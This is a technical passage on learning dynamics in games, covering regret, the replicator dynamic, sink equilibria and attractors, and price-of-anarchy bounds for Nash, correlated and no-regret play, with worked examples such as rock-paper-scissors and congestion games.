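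The learner's total is 0, and no fixed action would have earned more, so it has no external regret. But playing Middle whenever it played Right would have earned it 900 more, so its swap regret is 0.45 per round. Hartline proves that an opponent can't gain a lasting advantage of this kind over a learner whose swap regret vanishes.

Even vanishing swap regret constrains play from one round to the next only a little. Piliouras and colleagues construct a six-player game with two actions per player in which the replicator dynamic moves chaotically from certain symmetric starting points. Average play still converges to a correlated equilibrium at rate $1/T$.

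### Close to Nash or strictly stable on average

One result about optimistic mirror descent connects average play to what happens in single rounds. Mirror descent is a family of learning rules that includes projected gradient ascent. Each step moves towards higher payoffs, with a penalty for moving far from the current strategy. The optimistic version uses the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones.

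Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, consider two players who both use this method. For any small enough $\varepsilon$, suppose their learning rate is of order $\varepsilon^2$ and they play for a number of rounds that is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. Then one of two things happens:

- in at least one round, their mixed strategies form an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium;
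- their average play is a CCE in which every fixed deviation strictly loses, by a margin at least polynomial in $\varepsilon$.

The proof uses a bound on each player's regret that increases with the opponent's movement and decreases with the player's own. If both strategies barely moved, each would be close to a best reply and play would be near a Nash equilibrium, so the strategies must keep moving as long as play stays away from Nash equilibria. With two players, their movements are linked closely enough for both regrets to fall by at least a fixed amount per round on average. A total regret of $-cT$ means that every fixed action would have earned at least $c$ less per round on average than the player did.

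In a zero-sum game, the sum of the two players' regrets can't be negative, so play must come close to a Nash equilibrium. In other games, play that stays away from Nash equilibria leads to an exact CCE after a number of rounds that doesn't grow as the target error shrinks. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can find a good approximate Nash equilibrium in every two-player game, so play must sometimes stay away from Nash equilibria.

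The link between the players' movements does not hold with three or more players. The proof also requires a smooth penalty, so it does not cover multiplicative weights, which uses an entropy penalty. The constant-regret results of 2026 have neither restriction, but they guarantee only that the gain from deviating shrinks towards zero, not that deviating makes a player strictly worse off.

A strict margin also doesn't rule out dominated actions, as the CCE on A1 and A2 in the four-action game showed.

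## Predicting where learning settles from day to day

A record of play that is half (Stop, Go) and half (Go, Stop) could come from two drivers who alternate every day, or from two who swap roles once, halfway through. The average is the same CCE in both cases, but the best guess about tomorrow differs. Predicting the path of play requires knowing the players' learning rule. Most of the theory concerns the replicator dynamic and related dynamics, which run in continuous time.

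### The replicator dynamic and follow-the-regularized-leader

Let $x_i(b)$ be the probability with which player $i$ currently uses action $b$. In the replicator dynamic it changes at the rate

$$\dot x_i(b) = x_i(b)\,\big[u_i(b, x_{-i}) - u_i(x)\big].$$

An action's probability grows while the action earns more than the player's current mixture, and shrinks while it earns less. Multiplicative weights approaches this dynamic as its learning rate goes to zero. An action that starts with probability zero stays there, while any other action's probability can approach zero but never reaches it.

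The formula gives a very short regret bound. Divide by $x_i(b)$ and integrate from time 0 to time $T$. If the player starts by using all $k$ actions equally,

$$\int_0^T \big[u_i(b,x_{-i}) - u_i(x)\big]\,dt = \ln x_i(b)\Big|_{t=T} - \ln\frac1k \;\le\; \ln k.$$

With three actions, total regret never exceeds 1.1, however long play lasts and whatever the opponents do.

Follow-the-regularized-leader is a larger family of rules. Each player keeps a running total $y_i(b)$ of what every action would have earned so far, and plays the mixture

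$$x_i = \arg\max_{x}\Big\{\sum_b y_i(b)\,x(b) - h(x)\Big\}.$$

The penalty $h$ discourages the player from putting all probability on the action with the highest total payoff so far. With $h(x)=\sum_b x(b)\ln x(b)$, the learning rule is the replicator dynamic. With $h(x)=\tfrac12\sum_b x(b)^2$, a player can drop an action completely and take it up again later. A penalty is called steep if its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, which keeps every action in use. Abbadi and colleagues cite a general result that total regret under any penalty in this family is at most the difference between the largest and smallest values of $h$. For three actions and the quadratic penalty, that difference is 1/3.

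### Ever longer phases in rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors with punished ties, neither player's strategy changes if both start exactly at the uniform mixture. If both start near it with identical strategies, they converge to it. But a small difference between their strategies grows like $e^{t/2}$, doubling about every 1.4 units of time, so the mixed equilibrium is unstable.

Near the six-profile cycle, play follows the arcs forever. At (Rock, Paper) the row player is losing, and their probability of playing Scissors grows from near zero. For a long time the players still seem to be playing (Rock, Paper), and then the row player switches fairly suddenly.

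The length of each phase follows from the running totals. Take four successive phases of lengths $T_0$ to $T_3$, starting just after the row player has switched from Paper to Rock, when those two actions have equal totals:

| Phase | Length | What happens to the row player's totals |
|---|---|---|
| (Rock, Scissors) | $T_0$ | Paper falls behind Rock by 1 per unit of time |
| (Rock, Paper) | $T_1$ | Paper falls behind Rock by 1 per unit of time, and Scissors catches up with Rock |
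| (Scissors, Paper) | $T_2$ | Paper falls behind Scissors by 2 per unit of time |
| (Scissors, Rock) | $T_3$ | Paper gains 1 per unit of time on Scissors |

The last phase ends when Paper has caught up, so

$$T_3 = 2T_2 + T_1 + T_0.$$

The same equation holds at every later switch, for either player, so in the long run each phase is about 2.55 times as long as the one before. If one phase lasts 10 units of time, the next five last about 25, 65, 165, 421 and 1,071. Each lap takes 273 times as long as the previous one.

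This calculation treats switches as instantaneous, which is exact for continuous-time fictitious play. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that the replicator's laps approach the same pattern as the totals grow. Mathematicians call such a path a heteroclinic cycle. The possible paths can be more varied when ties have other payoffs. *Cyclic dominance in a two-person Rock-Scissors-Paper game* (2016) describes a network of heteroclinic cycles through all nine profiles, including some in which only one player goes from loss to tie to win.

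Average play never settles here. At the end of each phase, that phase accounts for 61% of all the time so far, the previous one for 24%, and the one before that for 9%. At the end of a (Rock, Paper) phase, the column player has used Paper 61.5% of the time, Scissors 33.3% and Rock 5.1%. The row player has earned 0.28 on average and would have earned the same by always playing Rock or always playing Scissors. One phase later, the row player's average is 0.72.

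The averages therefore move around a loop of CCEs that Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer named the Shapley polygon in 1995. These CCEs are all on the boundary of the CCE set and give players exactly what their best fixed action would earn. The uniform distribution on the same six profiles gives players 1/2 more than their best fixed action would, but learners on this path never approach it.

Real learners would probably not produce phases this long. The phases grow because the probabilities of neglected actions become extremely small and take longer and longer to recover. If exploration or rounding error keeps every probability above one in a million, a losing player needs only about $\ln 10^6 \approx 14$ units of time to switch. Forgetting has a similar effect. Biggar and Papadimitriou recount that Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009) studied players who give more weight to recent play, and found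 that their average settles at a single point inside the cycle. They argued that this point predicts behaviour better than the Nash equilibrium does, and several laboratory experiments have since explored the idea.

### The attractor conjecture

An attractor is a smallest set of mixed profiles to which all nearby paths converge. In *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game*, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) proposed making the long-run behaviour of learning the central object of game theory, in place of the Nash equilibrium. They suggested using the sinks of the preference graph as a substitute for attractors, which are hard to compute. The ranking method α-Rank is based on the same idea.

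Comparing the two requires a set of mixed profiles for each sink. The span of a set of profiles consists of all mixed profiles whose possible outcomes all lie in that set. For example, the span of the six-profile cycle is its six edges. Along each edge, one player mixes two actions and the other plays a single action.

Biggar and Shames (2022), in *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph*, proved that every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains a sink. The argument has three steps:

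1. After a change of variables, the dynamic preserves volume in the region where every action is in use. A whole neighbourhood cannot shrink onto a set inside that region, so every attractor includes points where some action is absent.
2. Absent actions stay absent, so those points form an attracting set of a smaller game. Repeating the first step in ever smaller games leads to a pure profile.
3. If a player would gain by changing action at that profile, even a tiny probability of the better action grows towards 1. The attractor must therefore contain every profile that the arcs can reach, and so it contains a sink.

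They also proved that the attractor contains the sink's whole span, so a game never has more attractors than sinks. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where all nine profiles form one sink, the only attractor is the entire strategy space.

One conjecture is that attractors and sinks match one to one. A stronger one is that the attractors are exactly the spans of the sinks. Both hold in potential games and two-player zero-sum games, but Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) showed in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* that both are false in general.

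### Why sinks can leak

The preference graph allows one change at a time, while learners can all change gradually at once. Imagine the traffic game as a square:

| | Stop | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | both players want to leave | equilibrium |
| Go | equilibrium | crash |

Suppose this square is part of a larger game in which other actions lead from the two equilibria back to (Stop, Stop), but never to the crash. Then every corner of the square except the crash belongs to a sink. A driver at (Stop, Stop) wants to go, but once one driver goes, the other wants to stop, so no arc in the square leads to the crash either.

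Now let both drivers start with the same small probability $w$ of going. Going earns $1-6w$ more than stopping, so

$$\dot w = w(1-w)(1-6w),$$

and $w$ rises to 1/6. The drivers now crash 1/36 of the time, although they started as close as one likes to a profile in the sink. Any attractor that contains (Stop, Stop) must also contain this mixture, so it is larger than the sink's span.

Biggar and Papadimitriou call a point like (Stop, Stop) a local source. A point in the sink's span is a local source if, in some smaller game that the span does not fully contain, the actions each player is using all earn that player the same payoff, and every unused action would earn strictly more. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a sink's span is never an attractor if it contains a local source.

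A local source can itself be a mixture. In matching pennies with a safe option, the preference-graph sink contains every profile except (S,S). Suppose both players use H and T equally and S with a small probability $s$. H and T each earn about 0.5 and S earns about 0.8, so both players shift towards S. As long as their strategies stay identical,

$$\dot s = s(1-s)(0.3 - 1.3s),$$

which takes $s$ to the equilibrium value of 3/13. The excluded profile (S,S) then has a probability of 5.3%. The even mixture of H and T is a local source, and the span of this sink is not an attractor.

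This refutes only the stronger conjecture. To refute the one-to-one version, Biggar and Papadimitriou needed two sinks inside a single attractor. Their three-player example contains a game in which each player can switch or not, and everyone earns 1 if an odd number have switched and 0 otherwise. When nobody has switched, any one player gains by switching. Nobody gains by a further change after that, so no path of arcs leads to the profile where all three have switched. But if all three switch with the same probability $w$,

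$$\dot w = w(1-w)(1-2w)^2.$$

This is never negative. Play rises to $w=1/2$, and from just above 1/2 it continues to 1. An attractor that contains the first profile must therefore also contain the last one. Giving two of the players extra actions puts these profiles in different sinks, so the whole game has two sinks that share one attractor.

This construction doesn't work with two players, because arcs always lead from a profile that both players want to leave to any pure equilibrium of the same small game. Biggar and Papadimitriou instead build a chain of replicator paths from one sink to another through three mixed points. The larger game again has two sinks and one attractor.

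### Tests for a given game

Several conditions guarantee that play starting near a set of profiles converges to its span:

| Candidate | Condition | Where the result holds |
|---|---|---|
| Pure equilibrium | Strict | All follow-the-regularized-leader rules |
| Product set: all combinations of some actions for each player | Closed under better replies | All follow-the-regularized-leader rules |
| Strict equilibria of a weakly acyclic game | No ties | Only attractors under the replicator and similar steep rules |
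| Sink that is a single cycle | One outgoing arc from each profile | Replicator, any number of players |
| Other sink in a two-player game | Pseudoconvex | Replicator |
| Any set of profiles | Closed and resilient to aggregate deviations | Replicator |

In all of them, ties count as arcs. Abbadi and colleagues prove that if a set of mixed profiles is stable under follow-the-regularized-leader, no strict improvement can lead out of the pure profiles it contains, so finding one such improvement is a quick way to reject a candidate set.

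A game can have several strict equilibria, and the starting point then determines which one the players reach. In the traffic game, the driver who starts with the higher probability of going ends up always going. Mixed equilibria never attract all nearby paths.

Ritzberger and Weibull proved this result about product sets for the replicator in 1995, and Abbadi and colleagues extend it to the whole family of rules, including those that drop actions. For steep rules, a product set's span attracts all nearby play if and only if the set is closed. Closure does not determine how play behaves inside the set.

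A game without ties is weakly acyclic if every sink contains a single profile. Most random games with many players and at least one pure equilibrium pass this test. Passing does not rule out every other long-run path, because some paths attract many starting points without being attractors.

**Single cycles.** Biggar and Papadimitriou proved in February 2026 that a sink consisting of one cycle is always a replicator attractor, whatever the payoff sizes. This covers Shapley's game and James Jordan's 1993 three-player cycle, for which earlier proofs needed special payoffs. At each profile on such a cycle, only one change of action is profitable, so no other action can divert play. If the cycle has more than four profiles, play must spend longer and longer near each successive profile.

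A four-profile cycle, by contrast, spans a full square of mixed strategies, and the replicator circles the mixed equilibrium inside the square instead of moving out to the edges. Its average converges to that equilibrium. In the version of matching pennies that gives the row player 3 for matching on H, the average therefore approaches the unique CCE, with weights of 1/8 and 3/8, which no random walk on the graph could produce.

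Cycles that are not sinks can also be stable, depending on the payoffs. One lap of the cycle multiplies the players' running totals by a matrix. The cycle is stable if the matrix has a single largest eigenvalue that is real and greater than 1, and the corresponding eigenvector gives every phase a positive length. In rock-paper-scissors with punished ties, that eigenvalue is the factor of 273. *Fictitious Play in 3x3 Games* (2007) computes a cycle of this kind in a family of games with one adjustable payoff, and finds that it exists for only part of the payoff's range. Checking whether a given cycle is stable takes polynomial time, but it is not known whether a stable cycle can be found in polynomial time. Most stable cycles attract an open set of starting points but are not attractors, because some paths that begin with certain actions absent move away from the cycle.

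**Pseudoconvex sinks.** In a two-player game, look for pairs of actions for each player whose four profiles include exactly three from the sink. At the corner opposite the missing profile, add up what each player would gain by switching alone to the other action. The sink is pseudoconvex if this sum is at most zero for every such square. (The formal definition asks for a negative sum, but Biggar and Papadimitriou's own examples include cycles where it is zero.)

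At (Stop, Stop) in the traffic square, each driver gains 1 by going, so the two changes sum to 2 and the test fails. In rock-paper-scissors with punished ties, one square is made from (Rock, Paper) and (Scissors, Scissors). At (Rock, Paper), the row player would gain 1 by switching to Scissors, and the column player would lose 1 by switching to Scissors. The two changes sum to zero there and in the other five squares, so the sink passes the test.

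**Resilience to aggregate deviations.** Abbadi and colleagues extend this kind of test to any number of players. For a profile $a$ in the set $H$ and a profile $c$ outside it, define

$$\Phi(a,c) = \sum_i \big[u_i(c_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\big].$$

Each term is what player $i$ would gain at $a$ by switching alone to their part of $c$. The set is resilient if $\Phi(a,c)\le 0$ for every such pair. If all the sums are strictly negative, the result extends from the replicator to other steep rules.

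The reason is visible in the replicator formula. Let $\pi(c)$ be the probability of profile $c$ when the players draw their actions independently. The product rule gives

$$\dot\pi(c) = \pi(c)\sum_a \pi(a)\,\Phi(a,c).$$

Near the span of $H$, almost all the probability is on profiles $a$ in $H$, and their terms cannot make $\pi(c)$ grow. Since $H$ is also closed, some of the terms are negative enough to shrink the total probability outside $H$.

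In rock-paper-scissors with punished ties, $\Phi(a,c)$ is −2, −1 or 0 for every decided profile $a$ and every tie $c$, so the six-profile cycle is resilient. With $n$ players, checking a set takes about $n$ payoff comparisons for each pair $(a,c)$, or about 3 billion for a sink of 1,000 profiles in a game with three players who have 100 actions each. Resilient sets can be found by drawing an arc from $a$ to $c$ whenever $\Phi(a,c)>0$ and looking for sets that no arc leaves. The number of steps this takes is on the order of $n$ times the square of the number of profiles, or about 3 trillion in the same game, far more than finding the ordinary sinks takes.

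A set that fails the resilience test can still be stable. Abbadi and colleagues give a closed product set that attracts nearby play even though one of its sums is $-3+5=2$. In two-player games, pseudoconvexity is less demanding than the resilience test because it checks only the squares with one missing corner. The cycle theorem covers some sets that fail both tests. If beating Paper with Scissors gave the row player a payoff of 2 instead of 1 in rock-paper-scissors, the sum at (Rock, Paper) would be $2-1=1$ and the cycle would fail both. It would still be an attractor by the cycle theorem because it would still be a single-cycle sink.

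### What the graph leaves out

Abbadi and colleagues also found a very small game with an unstable sink. Player 1 chooses Front or Back, player 2 Left or Right, and player 3 Top or Bottom. The sink contains every profile except (Back, Left, Bottom).

While player 3 stays at Top, the other two play matching pennies. If they mix evenly, player 3 averages 1/2 from Top and 2.5 from Bottom. Bottom gives 10 when the others play Front and Left, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise. Player 3 therefore moves towards Bottom. The other two stay close to even mixing for long enough that the excluded profile gains substantial probability, however rarely player 3 used Bottom at the start. Abbadi and colleagues prove that this happens under every follow-the-regularized-leader rule that meets their smoothness conditions.

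No pure profile in this sink is a local source, but the even mixture at Top is one. It is still unknown whether every unstable sink has a local source of some kind.

Payoff sizes can also affect the paths that learning takes when games have the same preference graph and attractors. Abbadi and colleagues simulate four games with identical preference graphs that differ in a single payoff. In all four, the only attractor is the entire strategy space, but the paths become more complicated from one game to the next and approach different parts of the boundary.

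Attractors can also be too large to be informative. In the two-by-three game from the section on sinks, all six profiles form one sink, so the only attractor is the whole strategy space. But Middle always gives the column player a payoff 1 higher than Right does. Under the replicator, the ratio of Right to Middle falls as $e^{-t}$ whenever both are in use at the start, so Right disappears. The attractor has to include Right because its definition covers all nearby starting points, including those where Middle is absent and Right can grow. Deleting strictly dominated actions before applying the tests avoids this problem.

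### From the path back to the average

If the span of a sink attracts a no-regret dynamic, average play (the time average of each profile's probability) from nearby starting points can only approach CCEs on that sink. Regret per unit of time vanishes, so every limit of these averages is a CCE, by the argument in the previous section. As play converges to the span, the probability of each profile outside the sink goes to zero, and so does its average, which leaves all of the limit's probability on the sink.

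A linear programme over the CCEs on an attracting sink then gives bounds on long-run average payoffs. The bounds can be loose. On the six-profile cycle of rock-paper-scissors with punished ties, one CCE puts equal probability on (Rock, Paper), (Paper, Scissors) and (Scissors, Rock), so the row player always loses and earns 0. Switching to any fixed action would also earn 0 on average. Swapping the players' roles gives a CCE in which the row player earns 1, so the programme allows any average from 0 to 1. The average payoffs of replicator learners near the cycle swing only between 0.28 and 0.72.

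An unstable sink also supports a CCE, because closure under better replies is enough for one to exist, but learners who start near the sink may not approach it. In matching pennies with a safe option, two identical learners who start near the even mixture of H and T end at the mixed equilibrium. Their average play converges to a CCE that gives (S,S) a probability of 5.3%, so this CCE is not confined to the sink.

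The outcome changes if these learners still use H and T equally but one starts with slightly more S than the other. That player ends up always playing S, while the other keeps mixing H and T. Play leaves the neighbourhood of the sink's span and later returns to it. The players then earn 0.8 and 1, at profiles that score 0 in the ranking by Yan and colleagues.

Average play can even approach a CCE that puts no probability on any sink equilibrium. One example is Viossat's game with the extra action Wait, where the payoffs are 0.1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Two replicator learners that start with identical strategies stay identical, so they move together from (Rock, Rock) to (Paper, Paper) to (Scissors, Scissors). For games of this type without Wait, *Game Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (2012) describes how the players approach this cycle and their average strategies approach a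 triangle, unless they start at the uniform mixture.

While both play Rock, Scissors falls behind by 1 per unit of time. Once both have switched to Paper, Scissors catches up by only 0.1 per unit of time, so each phase is ten times as long as the one before. If the players start close enough to the cycle, Wait also dies out, because it earns −0.2 against each of the other three actions, and so they never settle on (Wait, Wait), the game's only strict equilibrium. At the end of each phase, the latest tie accounts for 90% of the time so far, the previous one for 9% and the one before that for 0.9%. Both players average 0, and no fixed action would have earned more.

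## Comparing total payoffs across the concepts

The price of anarchy measures how much players lose in total by choosing for themselves. In a game with costs, it is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost of any profile. In a game with payoffs, it is the highest total payoff of any profile divided by the total payoff of the worst equilibrium. Either way, 1 is the best possible value.

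Pure, mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria (CCEs) each have their own price of anarchy, which can only stay the same or rise in that order, because each concept includes all the equilibria of the one before. *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* (Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2007) defines a version for no-regret play. This is the price of anarchy for CCEs, since the long-run averages of no-regret play are exactly the CCEs.

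In the game with two drivers and two roads, without the useless charge, a road costs a driver 1 if the other driver avoids it and 2 if both use it. In the pure equilibria the drivers take different roads, for a total cost of 2, which is optimal. If both choose at random, they share a road half the time and the average total is 3. No CCE has a higher average total, because each driver can always commit to the road the other uses less, at an average cost of at most 1.5. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 for pure equilibria and 1.5 for the other three concepts.

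### Why one proof covers every CCE

Many proofs about pure equilibria also work for CCEs without any change to the bound. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, explains this with a property called smoothness. Let $C_i(a)$ be player $i$'s cost at profile $a$, and $C(a)$ the sum of all players' costs. A game is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if, for every two profiles $a$ and $o$,

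$$\sum_i C_i(o_i, a_{-i}) \le \lambda\, C(o) + \mu\, C(a).$$

The left side is the total cost of letting each player in turn switch alone from $a$ to their own part of $o$, and the inequality limits this total.

Now let $o$ be the profile with the lowest total cost, and draw $a$ from any CCE. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[C(a)] &= \sum_i \mathbb{E}[C_i(a)] \\
&\le \sum_i \mathbb{E}[C_i(o_i, a_{-i})] \\
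&\le \lambda\, C(o) + \mu\, \mathbb{E}[C(a)].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the definition of total cost. The second is the coarse inequality, applied once to each player's commitment to $o_i$. The third is smoothness. If $\mu$ is less than 1, rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[C(a)] \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\, C(o).$$

The same proof works for a pure equilibrium, without the expectations. It extends to CCEs because the deviation $o_i$ is a fixed action, which player $i$ can choose without knowing anything about the draw. A proof whose deviation depended on the equilibrium might not extend.

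The second line needs only the sum of the players' inequalities. If $R$ is the sum of the players' total regrets after $T$ rounds, their average total cost is at most

$$\frac{\lambda\, C(o) + R/T}{1-\mu}.$$

One player's negative regret can therefore offset another's positive regret. An early bound on the sum of regrets is enough here, although it was too weak to guarantee a CCE. Nadav and Roughgarden's *The Limits of Smoothness* identifies the full set of distributions that smoothness bounds cover, which is strictly larger than the set of CCEs. It also gives a refinement of smoothness for CCEs that can prove better bounds.

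### Congestion games with linear delays

In a congestion game, players choose sets of resources, such as the roads on a route. If a resource with $x$ users costs each of them $\alpha x + \beta$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nonnegative, the game is smooth with $\lambda = 5/3$ and $\mu = 1/3$.

The proof looks at one resource at a time. Suppose it has $y$ users in $o$ and $z$ users in $a$. When one player switches to their part of $o$, the resource has at most $z+1$ users, and this matters to the $y$ players who use it in $o$. Its contribution to the left side of the smoothness inequality is therefore at most $y\,(\alpha(z+1)+\beta)$. To bound the part with $\alpha$, we need

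$$y(z+1) \le \tfrac53 y^2 + \tfrac13 z^2.$$

This is clear for $y=0$. For $y=1$, the right side minus the left is $(z-1)(z-2)/3$, which is never negative when $z$ is a whole number. For $y \ge 2$ the inequality holds for every $z$. The part with $\beta$ is easier, since $\beta y \le \frac53\beta y + \frac13 \beta z$. Adding up the resources gives smoothness, and the price of anarchy is at most

$$\frac{5/3}{1-1/3} = \frac52.$$

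*Price of Anarchy* (Safari, 2005) describes an example by Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein that shows the bound cannot be improved. Four drivers travel between places U, V and W. The roads from V and W to U are free, and on every other road each driver's cost equals the number of drivers on it.

| Trip | Cost if everyone drives directly | Detour | Cost if everyone takes the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| U to V | 1 | through W | 3 |
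| U to W | 1 | through V | 3 |
| V to W | 1 | through U | 2 |
| W to V | 1 | through U | 2 |

If everyone takes the detour, the total is 10 instead of 4. This is still a pure equilibrium, because a driver who alone switched back to the direct road would be no better or worse off.

Roughgarden proves that smoothness gives the best possible worst-case bound on the price of anarchy in congestion games, whichever cost functions are allowed. The worst price of anarchy over a class of these games is therefore the same for all four concepts, though it can differ between them in a single game, as it does in the game with two drivers and two roads.

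### The price of sinking

Goemans and colleagues define a sink's total payoff as the average of the total payoffs in its states, weighting each state by the long-run share of steps at which their best-response walk is in that state. The price of sinking compares this average for the worst sink with the optimal total payoff.

The smoothness proof fails at its second line for sink equilibria. A player who always moves to a best response may do worse on average than with a fixed action, because other players move between its turns. This happens in the best-response sink of matching pennies with a safe option.

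Goemans and colleagues give an example where the loss is much larger. In this version, each of ten players either works or names a number. Working always gives a payoff of 1. One of the players who name a number wins 1.1, and the rest of them get nothing. The winner depends on all the numbers named, and any player can win by naming the right one given the others' choices.

The highest total payoff is 10.1, reached when nine players work and one takes the prize. But at any profile, a player who isn't winning does best by naming the winning number. Once everyone has moved, nobody works and the total stays at 1.1, so the price of sinking is 10.1/1.1, or about 9.2. Each player wins a tenth of the time and averages 0.11, though working would have earned 1. In a CCE each player must earn at least 1, so the total is at least 10 and the price of anarchy is at most 1.01.

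This is a valid-utility game. In these games each player's payoff is at least what their choice adds to the total value, the payoffs add up to no more than that value, and extra items add less when there are already more of them. Suppose also that extra items never reduce the value. If each player in turn switches alone from $a$ to their part of $o$, their payoffs after switching then add up to at least $W(o) - W(a)$, where $W$ is the total value. In a CCE players earn at least as much as they would by committing to these choices, so

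$$\mathbb{E}[W(a)] \ge W(o) - \mathbb{E}[W(a)],$$

and the average total is at least half the optimum.

On a best-response walk, only the player who moves is sure to get the payoff from moving. With $n$ players, the average payoff of a randomly chosen mover is at least $(W(o)-W(a))/n$, and the new total is at least the mover's payoff. In the long run this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[W(a)] \ge \frac{W(o) - \mathbb{E}[W(a)]}{n},$$

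so the average total is at least $W(o)/(n+1)$. The number game shows that this is nearly the best possible bound.

### The bounds side by side

These are the worst ratios for several classes of games:

| Class of games | Nash equilibria | No-regret play | Best-response sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid-utility, $n$ players | 2 | 2 | between $n$ and $n+1$ |
| Congestion, equal players, linear delays | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
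| Congestion, unequal players, linear delays | 2.618 | 2.618 | 2.618 |
| Congestion, unequal players, delays of degree $d$ | $O(2^d d^{d+1})$ | $O(2^d d^{d+1})$ | $O(2^{2d} d^{2d+3})$ |

The row for valid-utility games assumes that extra items never reduce the total value. The two rows with linear delays have the same number throughout because every sequence of strict improvements in these games ends at a pure equilibrium, so every best-response sink is a pure equilibrium. The entries in the last row are upper bounds, so they don't prove that sinks are worse than Nash equilibria in those games. Some games in that row have no pure equilibrium, but the smoothness bound still applies to their mixed equilibria and CCEs.

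Sink equilibria come much closer to the optimal total in congestion games than in valid-utility games, because a best response in a congestion game does only limited harm to the other players. If the mover gains a lot, the total delay must fall. Goemans and colleagues use this to show that, with linear delays, random best responses bring the expected total delay within a constant factor of the optimum after polynomially many moves. Reaching an equilibrium can take exponentially many moves.

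No-regret bounds also have an advantage when some players behave unpredictably. Blum and colleagues consider valid-utility games in which extra items never reduce the value, and add any number of players who may act arbitrarily. The average total is still at least half of what the no-regret players could achieve alone. The price of sinking has no such guarantee, because one player who doesn't best-respond can take play out of the sink.

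### When the goal isn't the total

All these bounds concern a sum over players. No-regret play can be much worse than Nash equilibria by other measures. Suppose that $n$ players each have one job of equal size and choose one of $n$ identical machines to run it. Each player's cost is the number of jobs on their machine, and the goal is to minimize the load on the busiest machine. The optimum is 1.

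With 100 jobs and 100 machines, a mediator could pick ten jobs at random, put them together on a random machine, and give each of the others a random machine of its own. A job's average cost is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.9$. A job that committed to one machine in advance would have an average cost of 1.99, counting itself and an average of 0.99 other jobs, so this is a CCE. The busiest machine always has ten jobs. If every job instead chose a machine independently and uniformly at random, which is a Nash equilibrium, the busiest would have about four on average.

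Blum and colleagues prove that with $n$ machines the ratio for no-regret play can grow at least as fast as $\sqrt n$, while the worst ratio for Nash equilibria grows only like $\log n/\log\log n$. In a Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently, so a large number of jobs is unlikely to land on the same machine. In a CCE the players' choices can be correlated so that this happens in every round, as long as each job is rarely among those sharing the crowded machine.

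### Sinks can be better or worse

In the example games, the best-response walk sometimes gives a higher total than the equilibria and sometimes a lower one:

| Game | Best profile | Best-response sink | Worst Nash equilibrium | CCEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies with a safe option | 1.8 | 1 | 1.23 | 1.23 to 1.8 |
| Rock-paper-scissors with punished ties | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Traffic game | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
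| Matching pennies with a prize of 3 for matching on H | 3 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The lower ends of the CCE ranges come from the payoffs players can guarantee themselves. In matching pennies with a safe option, a player who plays S with probability 5/13 and H and T each with probability 4/13 gets at least 8/13, whatever the opponent does. A CCE must give each player at least that much, so the total is at least 16/13, or about 1.23, which is more than the total in the best-response sink.

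In rock-paper-scissors with punished ties, the price of anarchy is infinite, but the price of sinking is 1 because the sink contains no ties. Replicator learners near the cycle also approach a total payoff of 1.

In the last game, the sink equilibrium overestimates the total payoff that no-regret learners get. The walk averages 1.5, but the learners average only 1.25, because (H,H), where the total is 3, comes up half as often in the unique CCE as in the walk.

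In all four games, the worst CCE has the same total as the worst Nash equilibrium. Monnot and Piliouras find that this is common but not universal in randomly generated games with costs. With two players and two actions each, the worst CCE has at most twice the total cost of the worst Nash equilibrium. If one player has a third action, the ratio has no upper limit. The best CCE can also be better than the best Nash equilibrium by an unlimited factor. In their random games, when the best CCE was much better than the best Nash equilibrium, the worst CCE was usually not much worse than the worst Nash equilibrium.

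### A cycle that is far better than Nash

Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier*, study three players in a circle who each choose H or T. A player's payoff depends only on their own choice and that of the player before them:

| Player's choice | Previous player chose H | Previous player chose T |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0 | 1 |
| T | $M$ | 0 |

In this three-player game, $M$ is at least 1. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player plays H with probability $1/(M+1)$ and earns $M/(M+1)$, so the total payoff is always less than 3. The six profiles where the players don't all make the same choice form a cycle, which is the game's only sink. At each of these profiles, one player earns $M$, one earns 1 and one earns 0, for a total of $M+1$. The equilibrium and cycle totals are about 2.7 and 11 when $M=10$, and about 2.97 and 101 when $M=100$. The ratio of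 the cycle total to the equilibrium total grows without limit as $M$ increases.

Best-response players reach the cycle by construction. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that replicator learners reach it too when $M$ is at least 7, unless they all start with the same probability of H. The total payoff rises whenever it is at or below the Nash level. Above that level, a different quantity shrinks until play reaches the boundary of the strategy space.

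Biggar and Papadimitriou recognised this as Jordan's three-player game, so their theorem on single-cycle sinks covers it for every $M$.

The set of CCEs includes this good outcome, since some correlated equilibria also have a total of $M+1$. But it also includes the Nash equilibrium, so a worst-case bound for CCEs is no better than one for Nash equilibria. Predicting the higher total requires knowing how the players learn.

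### Changing the payoffs without changing the incentives

Piliouras and colleagues object that the price of anarchy depends on features of the payoffs that don't affect behaviour. In the game with two drivers and two roads, suppose we subtract 0.9 from the cost of every trip. A driver's cost is now 0.1 alone and 1.1 when sharing a road. Every comparison between the roads stays the same, and so does the path of learners who use multiplicative weights. But the total cost is now 0.2 at the optimum and 1.2 at the mixed equilibrium, so the price of anarchy rises from 1.5 to 6. Subtracting 0.99 instead would raise it to 51, and adding 9 to the original costs would lower it to 1.05.

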